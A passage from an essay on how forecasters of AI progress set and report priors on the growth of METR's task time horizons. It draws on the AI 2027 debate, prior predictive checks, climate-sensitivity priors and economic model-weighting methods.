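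The AI 2027 forecasters' other method depended heavily on an assumed ceiling. They estimated when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, because 1.5 was their estimate for the best human. To do this, they fitted a logistic curve with an assumed ceiling of about 2. With a ceiling of 1.4, titotal noted, AI would never reach 1.5. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fitted value was close to the scores that AI had already achieved.

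Lifland considered that fit unreasonable because it implied a maximum score of about 0.5, when METR's reference solutions score 1. The forecasters had based their own ceiling partly on the scores of human experts. Both sets of scores are evidence of what is achievable on the tasks, and they don't depend on when anyone expects a superhuman coder. They support a ceiling of at least 1 much better than a ceiling of exactly 2, but the forecasters report that moving the ceiling by 0.25 changes the date by only about half a year. A forecaster who expects a plateau in time horizons would need evidence of the same kind, such as a type of long task on which more training has stopped helping.

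Sceptics can count a limit twice, just as optimists can count acceleration twice. Suppose a forecaster expects a shortage of chips and investment to lengthen the horizon's doubling time from four months to six. A horizon of 16 hours would then grow to about 16,400 hours, or eight work-years, in five years. If she also sets d to 1.1 because "exponentials run out of resources", it would reach only about 2,500 hours, or 15 months of work. If her only reason for the second adjustment is the same shortage of chips and investment, counting it twice has cut her forecast by a factor of more than six.

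She could still have a separate reason for setting d above 1, such as evidence that combining large pieces of work gets harder as projects grow. That would be a claim about how much effective compute each doubling needs, and its truth wouldn't depend on how many chips there were.

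## Ways to set and report the prior openly

Many of these mistakes are hard to spot because the forecaster chose her prior, looked at the forecast and studied the trend in no fixed order. Afterwards nobody can tell which of the three influenced the others, and she may not know herself. She can avoid much of this by working in six steps:

1. State each argument as a claim about a quantity that someone could measure.
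2. List the evidence for and against the claim that doesn't come from the trend.
3. Estimate a range for the quantity before seeing what forecast it produces.
4. Simulate forecasts from the prior alone and look for impossible results.
5. Work out the weight of each curve family from the range.
6. Update the weights with the trend data.

Working in this order doesn't make a prior correct. It leaves a record, so that a critic can find the step where they disagree.

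### Turning arguments into measurable claims

"AI will speed up AI research" is too vague to assign a prior weight to, since AI was already speeding up research slightly in early 2025. A usable claim specifies a quantity and a value, and often a period. The table gives possible versions of three arguments.

| Argument | Measurable claim | Evidence that doesn't come from METR's chart |
|---|---|---|
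| AI will speed up AI research | With a fixed stock of chips, r is above 1.2 | Past software progress, and experiments that give research teams different computing budgets |
| Long tasks share skills | Between horizons of one day and one year, each doubling needs less effective compute than the last | How much more training AI needs to improve at long tasks than at short ones |
| Inputs will run short | By 2029, the leading companies' computing power grows less than 2.5-fold a year | Chip orders, power contracts and the companies' borrowing |

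Some evidence is only partly independent of the trend. Tadepalli used the growth rate of METR's horizon to calculate how often his simulations produce an explosion. A forecaster who takes her prior weight from that result and then updates it on METR's chart uses some of the same data twice. This does little harm here, because the horizon's growth rate hardly affected his result, but she should still record the overlap.

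### Estimating a range without seeing the forecast

Lifland's blinded estimates of d are an example of the third step. He compared how hard it is to lengthen the horizon at different points, without knowing which values of d his answers implied.

The conversion is simple. From one hour to one 40-hour week is about 5.3 doublings. If the step from one to four weeks needs a fraction x of the effective compute that the step from one to four hours needs, then

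d = x^(1/5.3)

His first answer implied a d of about 0.93, which means that getting from one to four years would need about two-thirds as much effective compute as getting from one to four weeks. His second answer implied a d of about 0.7, which means it would need only about an eighth as much.

This kind of comparison has two advantages over asking for d directly. Programmers have some feeling for how much harder one project is than another, but nobody has a feeling for d. It is also hard to steer the answer towards a preferred date, because few people can work out the 5.3th root of a fraction in their heads.

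The answer is very sensitive to this judgement, though. With a first doubling of four months, fractions of three-quarters, two-thirds and a half give singularities after about 76, 55 and 33 months. Someone unsure whether the later step needs two-thirds or half as much effective compute therefore has an uncertainty of almost two years in the date.

Lifland's estimates also come from only one person, who relied on his own coding experience and did not consider them very strong evidence. The 0.92 he finally used wasn't blinded, so readers need to see it alongside the blinded answers, as they can in his write-up.

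Statisticians have developed stricter procedures for obtaining such judgements. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which Anthony O'Hagan developed with Jeremy Oakley, a facilitator first asks each expert privately for the lowest and highest plausible values, then for the median and quartiles. Starting with the extremes makes experts less likely to cling to a first best guess. The experts then discuss why their answers differ and agree on a distribution that an impartial observer who heard them could reasonably hold.

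For d, the group could include Lifland, Hilton and some engineers with no particular view on when advanced AI will arrive. The facilitator would ask about projects of different lengths and never mention dates. This procedure still couldn't make up for the fact that no expert has watched an AI learn to do year-long tasks.

### Simulating forecasts from the prior alone

A parameter range that looks reasonable can imply absurd forecasts. A forecaster can test for this by running a prior predictive check, which means drawing parameter values from the prior and simulating the data they would produce.

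Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the check on air pollution in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*. They wanted to estimate fine-particle pollution around the world by combining satellite estimates with measurements from 2,980 ground monitors. They first tried very wide priors, of a kind that some statisticians recommend as "vague", and these produced impossible simulated pollution levels. They then used tighter priors centred on the assumption that the satellites are roughly right. The simulated levels were far more plausible, though they could still exceed 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre, which is extremely high. They recommend a prior that allows extreme but plausible data and gives no weight to completely implausible data.

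The same problem arises with time horizons. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and the next doubling takes four months. A forecaster with no view on whether d is above or below 1 might spread her prior evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. Her median forecast for three years from now is 8,192 hours, exactly what an exponential gives, so nothing looks wrong. The table shows the probability of an infinite horizon under her prior and under a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

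| Prior on d | Infinite within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even from 0.5 to 1.5 | 17% | 39% | 43% | 50% |
| Bell curve around 1 | 0% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Someone who meant to express ignorance has assigned a 17% chance to an infinite horizon within a year. She would probably reject that figure if asked directly.

The check lets the forecaster see her forecasts, so it could reintroduce the tuning that blinding was meant to prevent. She can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand which results would count as impossible. A horizon that becomes infinite next month might count, but an arrival date that is merely earlier than she expected should not. Gabry and colleagues also warn that the check is useful for evaluating a model but not for choosing between models.

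Lifland's blinded estimates give a harder case. If d is 0.93 for the first three doublings from 16 hours, up to about three working weeks, and 0.7 from then on, the horizon becomes infinite after about 19 months. A forecaster who finds this implausible can return to the original question and ask whether getting from one to four years would really take only an eighth as much effective compute. She can then publish both her first answer and any revision, but she shouldn't simply raise 0.7 until the date looks right.

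Simulation also exposes programming errors. The AI Futures Project says that running its model backwards in time before publication would have exposed the bug that moved its median by nine months.

### No scale is neutral

A forecaster who wants to favour neither side may prefer a flat prior, which gives equal probability to equal intervals of a quantity. But she has to choose the quantity, and that choice can determine the result. Climate scientists met this problem when estimating climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

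Warming has effects, such as more water vapour in the air, that cause further warming. If f measures the strength of this feedback, then

warming = W₀ / (1 − f)

where W₀ is the warming without feedback, roughly 1.2°C. With f at 0.5 the warming is 2.4°C, and with f at 0.9 it is 12°C. As Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, pointed out, this formula explains why estimates of climate sensitivity have a long tail of very high values.

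Suppose one scientist uses a flat prior on f from 0 to 0.9. The warming then lies between 1.2°C and 12°C, with an 11% chance that it exceeds 6°C. Another scientist uses a flat prior on the warming itself over the same range and gets a 56% chance. Neither has looked at any data, so the difference comes entirely from their choice of prior, even though both could claim to have assumed nothing.

Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005) showed in *Constraining climate forecasts* that, even with real observations, estimates of climate sensitivity depended critically on the researchers' prior assumptions. With a flat prior on sensitivity, the upper end of their 5–95% range was 11.6°C. For forecasts of warming during this century, they recommended a range that ended at 4.1°C. In a 2014 correction, they raised the 11.6°C to 14.5°C and said that other upper bounds changed by similar margins, but that their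 conclusion about priors still held.

Frame et al. had proposed that researchers use a prior that is flat in whatever they want to estimate. The climate scientist James Annan objected in *Comment on Frame et al.* (2006) that this rule contradicts itself. Suppose someone measures X as 2, with a standard error of 0.5. A flat prior on X gives a 2.3% chance that X is above 3. A flat prior on X⁴ gives a 7.8% chance that X⁴ is above 3⁴. For positive X these are the same event, so they can't have different probabilities. Annan added that a flat prior expresses a definite belief rather than ignorance, because it makes a value between 10 and 20 ten times as likely as one between 2.5 and 3.5.

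Models of automated research have the same problem, because small differences in feedback can determine whether growth slows or reaches a singularity. Growth accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1. Each prior in this table looks neutral on its own scale.

| Prior | Weight on acceleration |
|---|---|
| β/λ flat from 0 to 4 | 25% |
| λ − β flat from −0.5 to 0.5 | 50% |
| r flat from 0 to 4 | 75% |

Any continuous prior on λ − β that is symmetric about zero puts half its weight on a finite-time singularity. The version in the table also implies a 40% chance of a singularity within ten years if software efficiency initially grows at a rate of 1 per year. The symmetry of the prior doesn't justify that figure, though the forecaster may have good reasons for it.

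The choice of scale matters for narrower ranges too. One of Tadepalli's parameters, which ranges from 0.52 to 1.87, sets how quickly the amount of research work falls off as tasks get longer. He spread the probability evenly on a log scale, which puts the median at 0.99. An even spread on the ordinary scale would put it at 1.20. His capability returns are proportional to this parameter, so using the higher median would raise them by about a fifth. Outsiders can check this because he reports the distribution of every input.

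Annan's remedy was to use all the available evidence. *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011) quotes an abstract in which he and his colleague Julia Hargreaves found that a flat prior on sensitivity has unacceptable properties and can't produce meaningful results. With more reasonable assumptions, they found a 95% upper limit for climate sensitivity close to 4°C. Better evidence about feedback also helps. Hannart and colleagues (2009) found that even in Roe and Baker's own framework, narrowing the uncertainty about feedback narrows the uncertainty about warming almost in proportion.

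A forecaster of AI progress has less evidence than climate scientists do, so her forecast may unavoidably depend on the scale she chooses. She can then repeat it with a second reasonable scale and publish both results. If the results differ greatly, her evidence is too weak to support either as the answer.

### From a range to family weights

Once the forecaster has a range for d, she can calculate the family weights instead of choosing them. Suppose her median is 0.95, with an 80% interval from 0.88 to 1.02, and she represents this with a bell curve. The curve gives zero probability to d being exactly 1, which is exact exponential growth, so she has to decide which values are close enough to 1 to count as exponential.

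| Values of d that count as exponential | Superexponential | Exponential | Subexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 to 1.02 | 71% | 19% | 10% |
| 0.95 to 1.05 | 50% | 47% | 3% |

Both rows describe the same beliefs, and they produce the same forecast if she simulates directly from her distribution of d. Two people who publish weights of 71% and 50% on superexponential growth may therefore hold the same beliefs. Family weights are a useful summary, but readers also need the underlying distribution and the boundaries of each family.

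Her formula gives no weight to a ceiling. If she thinks a ceiling is possible, she has to set aside some weight for saturating growth and scale the others down. With 10% on saturating growth, the second row becomes 45%, 42% and 3%.

### Deciding how much data a theory is worth

A forecaster who uses family weights divides her belief between separate theories. Economists have another method, which moves the estimate towards a theory's prediction without fully imposing the theory.

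*Priors from General Equilibrium Models for VARs* (Del Negro and Schorfheide, 2003) combines two models for forecasting the American economy. One is a statistical model that predicts output growth, inflation and interest rates from the past values of all three. It is flexible, but has so many parameters that it easily fits noise. The other is a small theoretical model of how households, companies and the central bank behave. It has far fewer parameters, but its assumptions are too simple to be exactly true.

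In outline, they added artificial observations from the theoretical economy to the real ones and estimated the statistical model on both. Let w be the number of artificial observations divided by the number of real ones. The theory has no influence when w is 0, and the estimates move towards its predictions as w grows.

Del Negro and Schorfheide used the data to help choose w, the ratio of artificial to real observations, by calculating how probable the model made the real observations at each candidate value. The best value was usually around 0.6, or 48 artificial observations for 80 real ones, but anything between 0.5 and 2 fitted about equally well. Forecasts were most accurate at moderate weights and worsened sharply as w approached infinity. Long-range forecasts benefited from a higher weight on the theory than short-range ones did. A simple and partly false theory was therefore useful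 as long as the forecasters didn't trust it completely, though Del Negro and Schorfheide warn that their results are specific to the models they used.

For example, to apply the method to time horizons, suppose a curve fitted to 15 AI models gives d = 0.98, while theory suggests 0.92. If each artificial AI model carries as much information about d as a real one, the combined estimate is a weighted average of the two values. The table shows how long the horizon then takes to grow from 16 hours to ten work-years if the first doubling takes four months.

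| Artificial models | w | Combined d | Months to ten work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 38 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 0.965 | 35 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.95 | 33 |
| 45 | 3 | 0.935 | 31 |

"I think the argument is worth about five AI models" is easier to dispute than "I find the argument fairly convincing". A forecaster can also add artificial models gradually and watch how the fit to the real data changes. In *On the Fit of New-Keynesian Models*, Del Negro, Schorfheide and colleagues (2006) did the reverse with a larger economic theory, relaxing its restrictions step by step to learn how badly it was wrong.

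Forecasters of AI progress probably can't choose w from the horizon data as well as Del Negro and Schorfheide could from economic data. Del Negro and Schorfheide could compare forecasts with outcomes over 90 quarters, whereas METR's chart has few leading models, and several curve shapes fit it about equally well. AI forecasters will therefore have to choose w largely by judgement, or show results for several values.

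Using a single w also assumes that a theory is equally reliable at every forecast horizon. Sims (2016), in *Making Macro Models Behave Reasonably*, extended the method so that economists can rely more on a theory's long-run predictions than on its short-run ones. This would suit the argument from infinite horizons, which implies that the trend must bend eventually but doesn't show whether it will bend next year. A forecaster could give that argument a lot of influence over d when forecasting several years ahead and very little when forecasting a few days ahead.

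### Showing the forecast for every set of weights

However she chooses her weights, the forecaster can let readers replace them with their own. Suppose the threshold of interest is a superhuman coder, and its chance of arriving by 2030 is 80% under superexponential growth, 30% under exponential growth and 5% under saturating growth. If S is the weight on superexponential growth and C the weight on saturating growth, both in percent, the forecast in percent is

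30 + 0.5 · S − 0.25 · C

Weights of 45/45/10 on superexponential, exponential and saturating growth give a forecast of 50%, and weights of 5/80/15 give 29%. Each 10 points of weight moved from exponential to superexponential growth adds 5 points to the forecast. The table covers a wide range of weights, with the remainder always on exponential growth.

| Superexponential weight | No weight on saturating | 20% on saturating | 40% on saturating |
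|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| 20% | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| 40% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 80% | 70% | 65% | Not possible |

The table depends on the conditional forecasts of 80%, 30% and 5%, which also need to be justified. If the superexponential family includes many curves with d close to 1, its forecast might be 50% rather than 80%. With weights of 45/45/10, the combined forecast would then fall from 50% to 37%, as much as if 27 points of weight had moved from the superexponential family to the one with the 30% forecast.

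Readers also need to know which arguments produced the weights. The forecaster can set aside each argument in turn and ask herself what weights she would have chosen without it. The answers below are hypothetical.

| Arguments included | Weights | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45/45/10 | 50% |
| All except shared skills on long tasks | 25/65/10 | 40% |
| All except automated research | 35/55/10 | 45% |
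| Neither of these two | 5/85/10 | 30% |
| All except limits on inputs | 50/50/0 | 55% |

Removing the two arguments for acceleration one at a time lowers the forecast by 10 and 5 points, but removing both lowers it by 20, because when only one fails, growth can still accelerate for the reason given in the other. Refuting the forecast therefore requires answering both arguments. Someone who rejects only the claim about automated research should still expect a 45% chance of acceleration.

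Before new measurements arrive, the forecaster should write down how they would change her weights. Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours and first doubles in four months. After 18 months, an exponential reaches about 360 hours, and a superexponential curve in which each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the last (d = 0.9) reaches about 820. If the first doubling is known to take four months, a measurement of 820 hours would favour superexponential growth by about 14 to 1, given METR's usual error of a factor of two. If it could take anywhere from 3.5 to 4.6 months, the ratio falls to about 5 to 1, because a faster exponential could also explain a high measurement. With the same range, a measurement of 360 hours would favour exponential growth by about 4 to 1.

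| Starting weights (superexponential/exponential) | Superexponential share after 820 hours | After 360 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 45/45 | 83% | 20% |
| 5/80 | 24% | 1.5% |

These shares exclude saturating growth. A forecaster who has published such a table can't later dismiss a result of 820 hours as another temporary jump, or treat 360 hours as a brief pause before the acceleration.

She can make similar commitments about the arguments. For example, she could commit to moving to the row that leaves out automated research if an experiment showed that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra computing power. She could then update her forecast on evidence about what drives the trend, without waiting for the trend to bend.

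### Whether to use numbers at all

titotal doubts that anyone should turn such uncertain beliefs into precise forecasts, and expects a model to have strong conceptual support, or a record of matching data, before people make decisions based on it. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, titotal declined to offer an alternative model because precise yearly forecasts "will only cement overconfidence" and leave people unprepared if reality turns out to be stranger. titotal recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

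The project agrees that plans should be robust, but Lifland replies that people can't avoid acting on some view of when advanced AI will arrive. Someone considering law school has to give up a lot now for benefits spread over a career. If they ignore AI because it is speculative, they act on an unstated prior that it is far away, and if they avoid all large commitments because the future is uncertain, they act on an unstated prior that it may be close.

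Lifland adds that "extreme uncertainty" is ambiguous. A person who thinks advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years gives it a 0.4% chance of arriving within four years. Another person might be just as unsure but give a little weight to the short timelines that many AI company leaders expect, which would make their estimate many times higher. The two would need different plans, but they might not notice that they disagree until they state their probabilities as numbers.

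Numbers also make errors easier to find. Daniel Kokotajlo describes a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whose median estimate was that running transformative AI would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computation than running GPT-4. Kokotajlo thought this was far too high. He could challenge the estimate because Sanders had stated it, rather than giving only the conclusion that such AI is unlikely.

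None of this answers titotal's point about overconfidence, because a number can be useful to the people who made it and still mislead others. The AI Futures Project's experience gives this worry some support. In November 2025, the project added a note to its website explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year for advanced AI, and that its medians were somewhat later. It also updated the timelines forecast to warn that the results rely substantially on intuitive judgement. By then, many readers had probably seen the date without either qualification.

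Forecasters can reduce this danger by publishing their models' results alongside their overall forecast. Lifland's two models originally gave medians of August 2027 and December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his overall median was 2030, mainly because he expected the factors he had left out to slow progress more than speed it up. Readers who see all three dates can tell that he didn't fully trust his models, which they couldn't learn from a single date.

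A table of weights can also show when a disagreement doesn't affect a decision. The two sets of weights above give a 50% and a 29% chance of a superhuman coder by 2030. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance exceeds 20%, both forecasters can adopt it without agreeing on the shape of the trend. They will disagree about a precaution that is worth taking only above 40%, but they will know that they have to discuss the weight on superexponential growth.
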